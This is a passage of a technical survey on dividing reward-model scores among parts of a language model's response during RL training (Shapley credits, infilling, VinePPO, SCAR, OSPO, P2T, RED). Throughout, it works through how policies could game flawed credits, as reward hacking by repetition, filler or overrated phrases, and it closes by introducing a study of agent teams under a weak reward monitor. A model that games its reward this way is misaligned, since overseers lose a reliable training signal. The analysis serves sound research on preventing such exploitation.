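This is the form for the causal setup that Janzing and colleagues use. In practice, a classifier decides which inputs belong to Z. If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values for any coalition differ by at most δ, however much they disagree elsewhere. If Z contains every input with a density above ε, the method also meets the condition of Yeh and colleagues, with a constant of 1/ε. Enlarging Z brings the credits closer to the off-manifold ones but weakens the guarantee from Yeh and colleagues' condition.

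In one test, the correct output depended only on x1, which had a correlation of 0.85 with x2. The on-manifold method ranked x2 above x1 for over 30% of data points, compared with 4% for ManifoldShap. After the researchers altered the model outside the region containing 99.9% of the data, the off-manifold method ranked x2 above x1 for more than half the points, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

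These results depend on some realistic inputs in which x1 and x2 differ. In the example where they are always equal, ManifoldShap and the method of Yeh and colleagues with (0, 0) as the replacement both give each feature 0.25, the same as the on-manifold method.

### Writing new text into the gaps

The on-manifold value of a coalition of response segments is the average score of complete responses that contain those segments. Cao and colleagues describe a similar but untested ideal for SCAR, in which the policy fills in the removed segments.

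A language model that writes from left to right can't do this directly when a kept sentence comes after the gap. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a filling m is

P(m | before, after) ∝ π(m | before) × π(after | before, m)

where π is the policy and "before" and "after" are the text on either side. One could sample several fillings from the policy and weight each by the probability that the policy would go on to write the kept text. This is inefficient if few of the samples lead naturally to that text. Prompting a language model to fill the gap is simpler, but then the fillings follow that model's habits, which may differ from the policy's.

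Infilling changes what a credit measures. If the policy always writes that the bridge opened in 1932, the infilled version will contain the same date after the sentence is removed, so the sentence gets little or no credit, however important it is to the answer. This is reasonable in training, where there is no need to encourage something the policy already does every time. GRPO likewise gives no advantage to any response when the whole group scores the same.

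Giving credit to text that is only correlated with what the reward model rewards is more worrying. Suppose half the policy's responses are "It opened in 1932. I hope this helps!" and the other half are "It opened in 1930. I'm not certain, though." The reward model gives 4 points for the right date, 0 for the wrong one, and ignores the closing sentence. The table shows three ways of dividing the score of the correct response.

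| Source of the missing text | Neither kept | Date kept | Closing kept | Both kept | Credit of date | Credit of closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random other responses | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Infilling to fit the kept text | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing from the beginning | 2 | 4 | Not used | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Infilling gives the pleasantry half the credit because a response that ends with "I hope this helps!" always has the right date. Every text the reward model scored was one of the policy's normal responses, and every score was correct, so the misplaced credit comes entirely from the choice of value function.

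### Continuing from a prefix

The last row of the table avoids the problem by removing text only from the end. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this approach for mathematical reasoning. After each step, the policy writes K new continuations, and the average reward estimates the value of the unfinished solution:

V(prefix) = (1/K) × Σ R(continuation k)

The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy does not train on them directly.

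Janzing and colleagues distinguish between setting and observing, but for a prefix the two are equivalent. The policy writes the rest of the response from the prompt and the prefix alone, so nothing else can make a particular prefix occur alongside good continuations. A later sentence can't get credit for an earlier one, though an opening can still get credit for what follows. If the policy always gives the right date after "Certainly!" and the wrong one after "Well...", then "Certainly!" gets 2 points and the date gets none. That credit is accurate for this policy, because writing "Certainly!" more often would raise its average score.

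Zhang's survey of credit assignment cautions that feeding the text back into a model doesn't restore the model's exact internal state. This can add noise, so researchers should repeat identical branches to measure it. When an agent uses tools, the text may also omit facts about the agent's environment that affect the outcome. Zhang proves that in such cases, the text alone may not be enough to determine whether a step helped or hurt.

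Kazemnejad and colleagues tested their method on models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, with K = 9. To get reference values for the larger model, they used 256 continuations per prefix. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference values 70% to 90% of the time, while PPO's value function started lower and reached 65%. For most of the training, the value function did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for the larger model and five times as long for the smaller one. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model and one third for the smaller.

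These experiments rewarded correct final answers, so they don't show how well the method works with a reward model. But the method would suit a reward model, which would only have to score complete responses written by the policy. The credits would also add up to the response's score minus the policy's average score for the prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scores would cancel out.

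### The cost for ten segments

Suppose a response has ten segments, and each estimated value uses nine fillings or continuations, as in VinePPO. The counts below include one call to score the original response.

| Method | Texts to generate | Reward-model calls | Total text written, in response lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks, every coalition, v(empty) fixed at 0 | 0 | 1,023 | 0 |
| Infilling, every coalition | 9,207 | 9,208 | 4,608 |
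| Infilling around OSPO's unbroken runs | 477 | 478 | 304 |
| Continuing from each prefix | 90 | 91 | About 50 |

The third column of numbers assumes segments of equal length. SCAR's Owen values would reduce the compute needed for infilling. SCAR would use about 100 coalitions, the square of the number of segments, and need about 900 fillings at nine per coalition. Nine is also low, since Yeh and colleagues say that sampling an on-manifold value usually takes 10 to 100 model calls.

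Some of this work can be shared. The average score of a GRPO group can serve as the value of the empty prefix. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes TreePO, which generates responses as branches of a tree so that the model processes each shared beginning only once.

Nine continuations may still be too few for a reward model. If their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.67 for each average and 0.94 for the difference between two averages. In the bridge example, the sentence about trains and cars contributed only 1 point, which is about the same size as the standard error of the difference.

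The surrogate method of Frye and colleagues would not require generating any text. Developers could remove segments from the policy's responses and train a network to predict the reward model's score for the complete response from what was left, which would give fragments the training target they otherwise lack. However, most sentences occur only once in a set of responses. Sundararajan and Najmi warn about this situation, and Yeh and colleagues prove that a surrogate has the same flaw if it fits its training data perfectly. Any one sentence would identify the response, so the surrogate would predict the full score from it and give every segment equal credit. A useful surrogate would have to generalize across similar sentences, and developers would need to retrain it as the policy changed.

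### Whose text counts as realistic

For a reward model, "on-manifold" could refer to the responses in its training data or to the policy's current output. The two may be similar at the start of training, but they diverge as the policy changes. A sentence that is common in the policy's output may then be rare in the reward model's training data. Infilling with the current policy prevents errors caused by blanks and gaps, but it doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking. If the policy starts using an odd phrase that the reward model scores too highly, every infilled text that keeps the phrase may also score too highly. Yeh and colleagues identified this weakness in on-manifold values.

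Fillings that imitate the reward model's training data would keep its input closer to what it was trained on, but they could clash with the policy's own sentences. The policy's sentences would also be scored relative to the writing of whichever models produced that data. If those models were weaker than the policy, most of its sentences would earn positive credit for being better than theirs.

ManifoldShap suggests filtering the fillings instead. A classifier could learn to recognize text like the reward model's training data and discard fillings that don't resemble it. But the method also requires the original response to resemble that data, so it doesn't help once the policy's own responses no longer do.

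With an infilling model that doesn't change during training, a phrase can also keep getting credit after the policy starts adding it to wrong answers. In the earlier example, such a model has learned that "I hope this helps!" goes with the right date. Suppose the policy now writes "It opened in 1930. I hope this helps!", where the date is wrong. The complete text scores 0, as does the wrong date with any ending. When only the pleasantry remains, the infilling model still supplies the right date, and the score is 4. With an empty score of 2, the date gets a credit of −3 and the pleasantry gets +1, as it does in a correct answer. If the policy ended every response this way and the infilling model were retrained to match, the phrase would no longer help predict the date, and its credit would fall to zero.

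## When a wrong credit becomes an incentive

A reward model can misjudge a fragment without giving the policy a reason to exploit the mistake. Attribution only divides up a score, so if the parts still add up to the original score, the highest-scoring response stays the same. Cao et al. and Koo et al. each offer a proof that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged, and Nath et al. state without proof that the same guarantee covers OSPO. If they are right, wrong credits might slow training but wouldn't lead the policy toward worse answers.

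### Potential-based shaping

All three papers draw on a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to help an agent learn. Careless shaping can encourage the wrong behavior. For example, a robot that gets a bonus for each step toward its goal, but no penalty for steps away from it, may collect the most reward by walking in circles.

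The theorem identifies a safe kind of bonus. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the learner for the change in potential at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and γ is usually 1. A robot walking in circles then gains nothing, because it keeps returning to the same potential.

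With γ = 1, once the policy has written text s, the bonuses still to come add up to Φ(end) − Φ(s), because the potentials in between cancel. Φ(end) must be the same for every finished response and is usually 0, so the sum is −Φ(s). The policy's next token can't change this sum because s is already written, so the token that was best without the bonuses is still best with them. The argument fails if Φ(s) depends on anything the policy has yet to write.

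### The proof for SCAR

Cao and colleagues' theorem states that a policy is optimal under SCAR's rewards exactly when it is optimal under the original reward. The proof has four steps:

1. Subtract the original reward from SCAR's reward at each token. The KL terms cancel, which leaves F_t = α × (credit paid at t), minus α × r(x, y) if t is the last token.
2. Add up F_t over the response. The sum is α × (all credits) − α × r(x, y).
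3. By efficiency, and because v(empty) is 0, the credits add up to r(x, y). The sum is therefore 0.
4. Every response earns the same total under both rewards, so every policy has the same average total, and the same policies are best.

These steps are correct when γ is 1, the value Cao and colleagues used. They introduce the proof by saying that F must be a change in potential, but they never write down a potential. They prove only that complete responses earn equal totals, which is a weaker result.

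Koo and colleagues define a potential as a weight times the sum of the credits up to the current token. But those credits are computed from the finished response, including the text after the current token. The same opening can therefore have different potentials depending on how the response ends, so the potential is not a function of the state. The proof also uses the credits before the softmax, while the policy receives them after it.

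The gap matters because policy-gradient methods usually weight a token by its reward-to-go, not by the total reward. Ignoring earlier rewards is harmless if a token can't affect them, but with Shapley credits it can, because an early segment's credit depends on the text that comes later. The cases below apply the published formulas to invented scores, and none of the papers works through them.

### An empty score that varies

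Apart from the KL terms, SCAR's total reward is r(x, y) − α × v(empty), and fixing v(empty) at 0 removes the second term. But Cao and colleagues computed the credits with the SHAP package, which by default scores the fully masked text and measures credits relative to that score. An implementation that kept this default would subtract α times the score of a blank string.

The subtraction does no harm if the blank string is the same for every response to a prompt, or if it varies only in ways unrelated to the policy's choices. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses this in a proof for general reinforcement learning tasks. The method replaces some of an agent's actions with fresh samples from its policy, and the credits add up to the real outcome minus the outcome with every action replaced. The fresh actions are independent of the real ones, so subtracting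 that second outcome doesn't change the average policy gradient.

A string of blanks as long as the response doesn't meet that condition, because the policy chooses the length. Take two responses to the same prompt, with α = 1:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the complete response | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Score of the blank string | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total reward | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Suppose response 2 is longer and the reward model gives low scores to long runs of blanks. The policy then receives 0.9 points more for a slightly worse answer, and the ranking is wrong for any α above 0.1. Training would favor longer responses because their blanked versions score badly. Fixing v(empty) at 0, or scoring the prompt with no response, removes this incentive.

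### Taking credit from earlier text

With v(empty) fixed at 0, the totals are correct, but a later segment can still gain at the expense of an earlier one. Suppose the policy has written an opening, A, that scores 0.6 alone, and is choosing between two endings:

| | Ending B | Ending C |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the ending alone | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score of the complete response | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Credit of the opening | 0.70 | 0.35 |
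| Credit of the ending | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Ending B makes the better response, but the reward model overrates ending C when scoring it as a fragment. The opening is already written when the policy chooses an ending, so the ending's reward-to-go is only its own credit. C gets 0.55 and B gets 0.30, so training makes C more likely.

Let p be the probability of B after this opening. The average total is 0.9 + 0.1p, so raising p from 0 to 1 increases it by 0.10, but lowers the average reward-to-go by 0.25. The error is the 0.35 difference, which is the credit that the opening loses when C follows it. The opening's tokens are rewarded with the full total, but they don't determine which ending follows. Training can therefore settle on the response that scores 0.9, even though the theorem is correct that the one scoring 1.0 is optimal.

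With two segments, the difference in credit between two endings is half the difference in their scores when scored alone plus half the difference in their complete scores. An error on the fragment therefore counts as much as an equal error on the whole response. If C scored 0.2 alone, as B does, its credit would be 0.25 and B would rank higher. Overrating the fragment C by just over 0.1 is enough to reverse the order.

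Counting all the credits at every token would correct the bias, but every token would then receive the same total, which would eliminate the dense reward.

SCAR's mixing weight, α, helps only partly. At α = 0.8, C gets 0.62 at the final step and B gets 0.44. B scores higher only when α is below 2/7 (about 0.29). The KL penalty, weighted by β, also limits the damage. For a single choice, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of C over B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is C's reward minus B's. If those odds start even, the settings Cao and colleagues used for film reviews and instructions (α = 0.8, β = 0.2) raise the probability of C to 71%, whereas the true scores would lower it to 38%. Their summarization settings (α = 1, β = 0.05) raise it to 99% instead of lowering it to 12%.

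### Incentives without any scoring error

An ending can also take credit from the opening even when every score is reasonable. In the bridge example, "It opened in 1932." scores 3 alone, "It carries trains and cars." scores 1 alone, and the two together score 4. Suppose the policy instead follows the opening with "The year was 1932." This sentence scores 3 alone because it answers the question, but the pair also scores 3 because the second sentence repeats the first.

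With v(empty) at 0, the new fact earns a credit of 1.0 and the repetition earns 1.5. The repetition gets half the credit for the date because it would have been just as useful if the first sentence were missing. The repetition still scores higher at α = 0.8, by 1.8 to 1.6, and the new fact scores higher only when α is below 2/3. Even a perfect reward model would therefore not be enough to prevent the policy from learning to repeat itself.

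Dividing the text differently can have a similar effect. Suppose a response scores 1 if its opening and ending are both complete, and 0 otherwise. If each is one sentence, the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If the policy writes the same ending as two sentences, each of the three sentences gets 1/3, so the ending earns 2/3. This rewards breaking up later text into short sentences. Owen values remove the gain if the two new sentences form one group. If the first of them is grouped with the opening, the ending's share rises to 3/4.

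Li and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem, although their proof has a gap. They state that weighting each action by its own credit gives the same average gradient as weighting it by the whole outcome, but the proof uses only the sum of the credits. For example, suppose an agent makes two yes-or-no choices with even odds and earns 1 point if both are yes. After a first yes, the second choice changes the outcome by 1 point but its own credit by only 0.75, so the gradient for that choice is three quarters of the correct size.

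The method's direction is still correct because it draws new later actions whenever a replacement changes what came before, so a second choice never counts after a first choice it didn't follow. SCAR, by contrast, deletes the opening and keeps the ending, so an ending can gain from its score in a context where the policy never wrote it.

### Why differences between prefixes are safer

RED pays each token the change in the reward model's reading of the text so far. These rewards do fit the 1999 theorem. The potential of an unfinished response is its current score, the potential of a finished one is 0, and the reading for the prompt alone is the same for every response. The reward-to-go at any point is

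r(x, y) − (score of the text before that point)

The second term scores text the policy has already written, so only the final score can favor one choice over another. After the opening that scores 0.6, ending B earns 0.4 and ending C earns 0.3, regardless of how each ending scores as a separate fragment. If the reward model wrongly gave the opening 2.0, the endings would earn −1.0 and −1.1, and B would still earn 0.1 more than C. In the bridge example, the repeated date would earn 0 and the new fact would earn 1.

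This protection depends on exact returns. PPO's value function must learn to cancel out errors in the prefix scores. Suppose a phrase raises the current score by 2 points without improving the final one. The forecast of future reward should then drop by 2. If it drops by only 1, and the advantage is calculated using only the next forecast, the phrase looks 1 point better than it is. Averaging in later, accurate forecasts reduces this error, to 0.05 points at the common smoothing setting of λ = 0.95.

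Discounting also breaks the cancellation if the rewards are plain differences. With γ = 0.99, a phrase that adds 2 points now and loses them 50 tokens later has a net value of 2 − 2 × 0.99^50, or about 0.79. The policy could gain by raising the score early, even if the rise doesn't last. Li and colleagues also require undiscounted credits, because their outcome already includes the discount.

GRPO can also give the policy an incentive to change its number of steps, because it subtracts the group's average step reward from each step's reward before adding them up. If that average is −0.2, five extra steps that earn zero reward add 1 point to the sum before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the policy could gain by adding steps. If the average were positive, the policy could gain by leaving steps out.

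### Softmax shares

Other methods change the credits before the policy receives them, which creates further incentives. Koo and colleagues' softmax shares conserve the total if the method adds the rest of the original reward once, at the end. But every token gets a positive share, so any text added later reduces the shares of the text before it.

Suppose the score is 5 and the policy has written ten tokens with a credit of 0.5 each. If it stops, the end token has a credit of 0 and receives about 6% of the score, or 0.29 points. If it first writes nine tokens of filler that don't affect the score, the filler and the end token together receive 38%, or 1.89 points. The filler doesn't improve the response, but the policy receives far more from that point on by writing it. SCAR avoids this problem because a segment that never changes any score receives no credit.

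A negative score reverses the incentive. In the "I like apples" example with every score lowered by 5 points, "apples" receives −1.45 of the total of −2.9. Suppose replacing "apples" with "things" lowers the total to −3.5, with credits of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 for the three words. "Things" receives 24% of the penalty, or −0.84, so the policy gets a higher reward for the last word by choosing the less useful one. This encourages the policy to write weak later text, because most of the penalty then falls on earlier words. Shifting the scores until they are all positive would remove this problem, but the incentive to add filler would return.

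### Dividing by the sum of the credits

Nath and colleagues prove that OSPO's token advantages average out to the advantage of the whole response. That doesn't amount to potential-based shaping, which would have to preserve the ranking of choices at each point. Their proof also assumes efficiency, which OSPO's credits lack. For three segments and an empty score of 0, OSPO's credits add up to

[2v(ABC) + v(AB) + v(BC) − v(B)] / 3

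so the total depends partly on the scores of fragments. Dividing by whatever the sum happens to be keeps the average advantage correct, but the fragments still affect the shares.

Suppose the responses with endings B and C are in a group with two others that have different openings and score 0.3 and 0.2, and all segments are of equal length. GRPO gives the response with ending B an advantage of 1.13 and the one with ending C an advantage of 0.85. OSPO multiplies these by 0.6 for B and 1.22 for C, so C is reinforced more, at 1.04 against 0.68.

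This bias can correct itself. Once all responses in a group share the same opening and half use each ending, B's response has an advantage of +1 and C's has −1. OSPO then gives B +0.6 and C −1.22, which favors the better ending. When credits are positive, OSPO changes the size of each update but not its direction.

Negative credits can reverse the sign of a segment's advantage. With credits of 2, −1 and −0.5 in a below-average response, the two segments that lowered the score receive positive advantages of 6 and 3, so training would encourage them. A negative sum would cause similar reversals in good responses. Such a sum is unlikely in OSPO's shopping searches, where retrieval scores fall between 0 and 1, but a preference reward model can easily produce low or negative scores.

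### Absolute values

P2T rewards tokens for having a large influence, whether they raise or lower the score. Suppose one candidate token gives a step a score of 0.70 and has an influence of +0.1. Another gives the step a score of 0.66 and has an influence of −0.3. If the other tokens' absolute influences add up to 0.4 in both cases, the helpful token receives a reward of 0.77 and the harmful one 0.80. The policy would learn to prefer tokens that strongly affect the reward model's score, in either direction.

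At the default setting, a token in a step with a positive score receives between 1 and 1.5 times that score, so a worse choice can win only if its step scores more than two thirds as much as the better choice's step. P2T also adds each reward to the advantage of its own token instead of summing later rewards, and it calculates influence from text only up to the end of the current step, so credit can't shift from earlier steps to later ones.

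### Which errors training picks up

A reversed incentive affects the policy only if training acts on it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies which reward errors matter to policy-gradient methods. Its theory covers a single prompt, rewards for whole outputs, exact gradients and a simple type of policy, so it applies to credits for segments only by analogy.

In the simplest case, where outputs have no features in common, the policy's preference for an output grows at a rate equal to

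(probability of the output) × (reward of the output − average reward)

Errors on outputs that the policy rarely writes therefore have little effect at first. If C starts with a probability of 50% after the opening, the preference for C grows at a rate of 0.0625. If it starts at 0.1%, the rate is about 0.00025, which is 250 times slower. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare outputs barely change the trained policy. But the probability below which an error is safe shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee weakens in long runs.

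An error is also usually harmless if the reward stays below the initial average. If the reward model scored C alone at 0.25 instead of 0.2, C's credit would rise from 0.25 to 0.275, still below B's 0.30. Errors are more worrying in segments that the policy already writes fairly often, if they are large enough to raise the segment's credit above the average at that point. Stock phrases and closing pleasantries could easily meet both conditions.

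A wrongly credited segment doesn't need the highest credit to do harm. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre output can attract probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time when it starts out more likely than the best one. By the same logic, an error can help if the reward model underrates a common but mediocre phrase, because the policy may abandon it sooner and find something better. So the number of wrong credits isn't a good measure of the harm they do.

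### Designs that limit the effect

Rewarding only the change in score from one prefix to the next prevents credit for earlier text from shifting to later text. VinePPO's averages over continuations have the same advantage. But credit then depends entirely on the order of writing. If an explanation becomes useful only when a later sentence completes it, the later sentence is credited with the rise in score.

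With exact returns, prefix differences also give the policy the same incentives as a single reward at the end, so their benefit has to come from reducing noise. Subtracting the prefix score from the final score reduces noise only if the two are correlated strongly enough. If both vary by the same amount across responses to a prompt, the correlation must exceed 0.5; below that, the subtraction adds noise. Nikulkov found near-chance accuracy halfway through responses, which suggests that some reward models wouldn't meet this condition without further training.

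Keeping part of the original reward at the end is easier, because the final score then counts at every token. In the examples above, the better ending won once α fell below 2/7 or 2/3. No single value of α is safe, because a larger error on a fragment requires a smaller α. Reducing α also makes the reward less dense. Wu and colleagues, who developed P2T, suggest giving token rewards less weight when the reward model is unreliable, or increasing the weight gradually during training.

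Clipping limits how far one credit can push the policy. OSPO's clipped version keeps each token's advantage within two standard deviations of the group's advantages, or between −2 and 2 after GRPO's normalization. But clipping doesn't preserve the average advantage across a response's tokens. In a response with an advantage of +1, the multipliers 12, −6 and −3 become advantages of 2, −2 and −2. The average falls from 1 to −0.67, so a good response receives a negative push overall.

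Ranks avoid that problem. OSPO's ranked version gives the lowest-ranked token an advantage of 0 and the highest-ranked token twice the response's advantage, whatever the credits were. Negative credits can no longer reverse the direction of a token's update, and one badly overrated fragment can't take nearly all the credit. But ranking discards the size of the differences between credits. If three one-token segments are almost equally good, tiny errors determine which gets no advantage and which gets twice the response's advantage. In Nath and colleagues' shopping searches, ranking lowered retrieval quality from 0.522 to 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, and clipping lowered it to 0.495.

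## What training runs show and how to test for exploitation

In most published training runs, policies that receive rewards for parts of a response do better than policies that receive the whole score at the end (sparse reward). A few runs with attribution failed badly. None of the researchers designed their runs to test whether a policy exploits the reward model's errors on altered text, so the best available evidence is a comparison of the score that training was meant to raise with a separate measure of quality. Arrows in the table run from the baseline (sparse reward or GRPO) to the attribution method.

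| Method and task | Score that training was meant to raise | Separate measure |
|---|---|---|
| SCAR, summaries | 1.60 → 4.35 | Judge preferred SCAR 61.2% of the time |
| SCAR, instructions | 6.93 → 7.31 | Judge preferred SCAR 56.3% of the time |
| SHAP rewards, HH-RLHF | 5.94 → 5.91 | Win rate 48.7% → 54.0% |
| SHAP rewards, UltraFeedback | 4.35 → 4.46 | Win rate 57.6% → 53.8% |
| OSPO, clothing searches | 0.760 → 0.698 | Ranking quality on test queries 0.379 → 0.436 |
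| DATC, instructions | 10.87 → 13.35 | Win rate 37.4% → 49.6% |
| P2T, instructions | 10.87 → 10.96 | Win rate 37.4% → 36.4% |
| RED, instructions | 10.87 → 6.14 | Win rate 37.4% → 13.2% |

Ordinary reward hacking would raise the first number and lower the second. Exploiting credits may not raise either, because a later segment can gain credit at the expense of earlier text while the complete response gets worse.

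### Runs in which attribution helped

Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with sparse reward on three tasks, averaging five training runs for each. On held-out prompts, the reward model scored SCAR's policies higher on every task. For positive film reviews, the scores were 9.27 with SCAR and 6.86 with sparse reward. Some of the gain could come from having reward at every token, so the researchers also trained policies on a reward divided equally among the tokens. Compared with sparse reward, equal division raised the film-review score to 7.73, barely changed the summary score and lowered the instruction score to 6.17. SCAR's credits therefore seem to carry useful information about the text.

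Language-model judges also preferred SCAR's output, as the table shows. The summarization result matters most because the policy received its entire reward as credits and the KL penalty was weak. If blanks often caused large, exploitable errors, this run should have gone badly. But a good final win rate doesn't rule out a smaller distortion. A policy could learn faster from mostly sound credits and still write more of whatever the reward model overrates in fragments.

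Cao and colleagues also plotted reward against distance from the starting policy for the film reviews. At the same distance, SCAR earned more reward than sparse training, which they take as a sign that its improvements are genuine. The plot isn't enough to show this, because the sentiment classifier that measured the reward also supplied the training signal. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score also kept climbing while the separate gold score fell.

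Koo and colleagues measured win rates with AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers to a set of instructions with reference answers. Here the reference answers came from the starting model. On HH-RLHF, SHAP rewards led to a slightly lower reward-model score than sparse reward but a higher win rate. The researchers conclude that explanation-based rewards avoid overfitting to the reward model. On UltraFeedback, SHAP rewards led to a higher score but a lower win rate, as in reward hacking. However, a second benchmark, MT-Bench, rated the SHAP policy higher than the sparse-reward policy, at 7.81 out of 10 versus 7.17.

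These differences are small. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.8 points. The low win rate for sparse reward on HH-RLHF may also reflect a mismatch between training and test topics, since the same policy won 56% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's helpfulness questions. Koo and colleagues trained ten policies on each dataset, counting all variants. Across those ten, the correlation between reward-model score and win rate was 0.56 on HH-RLHF and about zero on UltraFeedback. Their results don't show that attribution consistently prevents or causes overfitting.

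Mathematics is a firmer check because a correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Wu and colleagues, who developed P2T, compared it with ordinary GRPO on four text models and one that also processes images. P2T was more accurate in all 40 combinations of model setting and benchmark, with average gains of 2.5 to 9.4 points. However, it also used a process reward model, which the GRPO runs did not. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the step scores alone accounted for nearly half of the gain, and dividing them within steps accounted for the rest.

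Doubling the strength of that division, from η = 0.5 to 1, lowered accuracy only from 53.8% to 53.2%. This is weak evidence that the credits are sound, because they change each token's reward only slightly, and whether the final answer was correct still counted throughout training.

Nath and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to rewrite searches for H&M clothing, with a reward based on NDCG, a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality. GRPO earned a higher training reward than OSPO (0.7603 versus 0.6975) but did worse on test queries. Its test performance collapsed between about steps 400 and 750, while its reasoning became shorter. Nath and colleagues call this reward hacking as overfitting. But the reward was the search engine's actual ranking quality, so GRPO may simply have overfitted the training queries.

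They also tested the trained policies with a different search engine. OSPO still ranked products better than GRPO, but its advantage did not transfer very well. On Amazon searches, OSPO's score fell from 0.522 to 0.394 and GRPO's from 0.418 to 0.301. On H&M searches, OSPO's lead shrank from 0.057 to 0.006.

OSPO used a preference reward model to score fragments only in its other task, summarizing customers' tastes. It won 49.1% of its comparisons with GRPO, lost 42.5%, and tied the remaining 38. That implies about 450 comparisons, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Scoring sentences out of context neither visibly hurt nor clearly helped in this run.

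### Runs in which attribution failed

When Nath and colleagues let OSPO skip middle segments, NDCG fell to 0.113, compared with 0.782 for the best version in the same group of tests. This result may not carry over to SCAR, which also scores text with gaps, because the tests didn't use a preference model and a search query with a phrase missing is still usable.

Nath and colleagues think this happens because skipping segments spreads credit across unrelated phrases, but too little sampling could also be responsible. Eight phrases have 255 nonempty combinations but only 36 unbroken runs. If OSPO's usual limit of 96 coalitions applied, it could score every run but fewer than half the combinations. The single published result can't distinguish between these explanations.

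Hu and colleagues report the worst result for an established attribution method, RED. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 2,000 prompts with GRPO, P2T, RED and DATC, using the same optimization settings for each. On AlpacaEval, RED won 13.21% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, while GRPO won 37.39%. Seven people chose the best of the four methods' answers to each of 120 prompts. DATC won 78 prompts, GRPO 20, P2T 18 and RED 4. RED's policy also got a much lower score from the reward model on complete answers, so it had not traded quality for a higher score.

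This is surprising because RED should give a policy the same incentives as a single final reward, provided that each token's advantage includes all later rewards. GRPO normally starts from one reward per response, and Hu and colleagues don't explain how they adapted RED to it, though the details could matter a great deal. If each token's advantage included only its own change, for example, a phrase could earn reward for raising the running score even if the next sentence lowered it again. If the response's advantage were multiplied by each token's change, training would reinforce tokens that lowered the score in a below-average response, because the product of the two negative numbers would be positive.

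The 13.21% may therefore reflect the adaptation more than RED itself. In the original tests by Li, Li and colleagues (2024), RED with PPO improved on sparse reward for all three base models on question answering. The gains were smaller with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which, like GRPO, compares several responses to a prompt instead of training a value function. The researchers think this algorithm depends more on the quality and variety of its samples.

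Attention-based credit did worse than ordinary PPO in the same tests, although Koo and colleagues found that it beat sparse reward on both their datasets. This method never scores fragments of text, so a failed run alone does not show that the reward model's errors on altered text were responsible.

### Noise, bias and exploitation

A bad run can result from noisy credit, biased credit or exploitation. Noisy credit has random errors, which favor no particular kind of text and mostly slow learning. Biased credit overrates the same kind of text from the first batch onward. Exploitation occurs when the policy responds to biased credit by writing more of the overrated text, so the average error grows during training.

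Hu and colleagues' variations on DATC help separate noise from bias. When they randomly shuffled the token weights within each response, the weights kept their sizes but lost their connection to the text. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 49.57% to 32.62%, about 5 points below GRPO, which weights all tokens equally. Noisy credit would be expected to cause such a drop.

Another version weighted each token by how strongly its update could affect the reward, ignoring whether the effect was good or bad. Its policy won 1.53% of comparisons, down from 7.00% before reinforcement learning, and its reward-model score fell from 3.75 to −4.02. The weights had the same limits and average as before, so misplacing them systematically did far more damage than misplacing them at random. One possible reason is that this version gave extra weight to surprising tokens in good responses and to predictable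 tokens in bad ones, which could make the writing erratic. Bias is enough to explain the collapse, and the experiment didn't track whether the bias grew as the policy changed.

RED's result could come from either noise or bias. It was much worse than the result with shuffled weights, which suggests bias, but RED's rewards are not limited as DATC's are, so noise could also have done more damage. The win rate fell with SHAP rewards on UltraFeedback, as it would under exploitation, but the drop is small enough to be chance.

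Bias can arise when an attribution method misjudges what drives the score. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied this in two reward models. A reward model's score is the sum of contributions from its internal components, so each component's share can be calculated directly. Nadaf compared each share with the change in score after replacing that component's activity with its activity on a worse response.

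The two measures did not agree. Their rank correlation averaged −0.256 over three pairs of responses in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which Hu and colleagues used in their experiments with Llama policies, and −0.027 in ArmoRM. For one Skywork pair, the last feed-forward layer had the largest share, at 5.6 points, but replacing the activity of the first feed-forward layer had the largest effect, at about 30 points.

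The finding is about parts of a network, not parts of a response, and each correlation comes from a single pair. It is most relevant to attention-based credit, which also relies on quantities from inside the model. SCAR and SHAP test influence by changing the input and measuring the result. But Nadaf's benchmark for influence has a problem similar to that of scoring masked text, because replacing activity inside a network can also create states that never arise normally.

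Hu and colleagues checked DATC's credits against the effects of real parameter updates. Across 100 batches, the correlation between DATC's predicted advantage over GRPO and the estimated advantage after one update was 0.62. Both numbers came from the reward model's gradient at the original responses, so the test can't detect errors that appear when the text changes.

A student project comes closest to a controlled test of whether credit assignment affects reward hacking. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park trained teams of three language models to solve coding problems together. A smaller model read their conversation and code and assigned the reward without running any tests. Park changed only the rule for dividing the reward and compared the smaller model's score with the share of problems whose code passed real tests.

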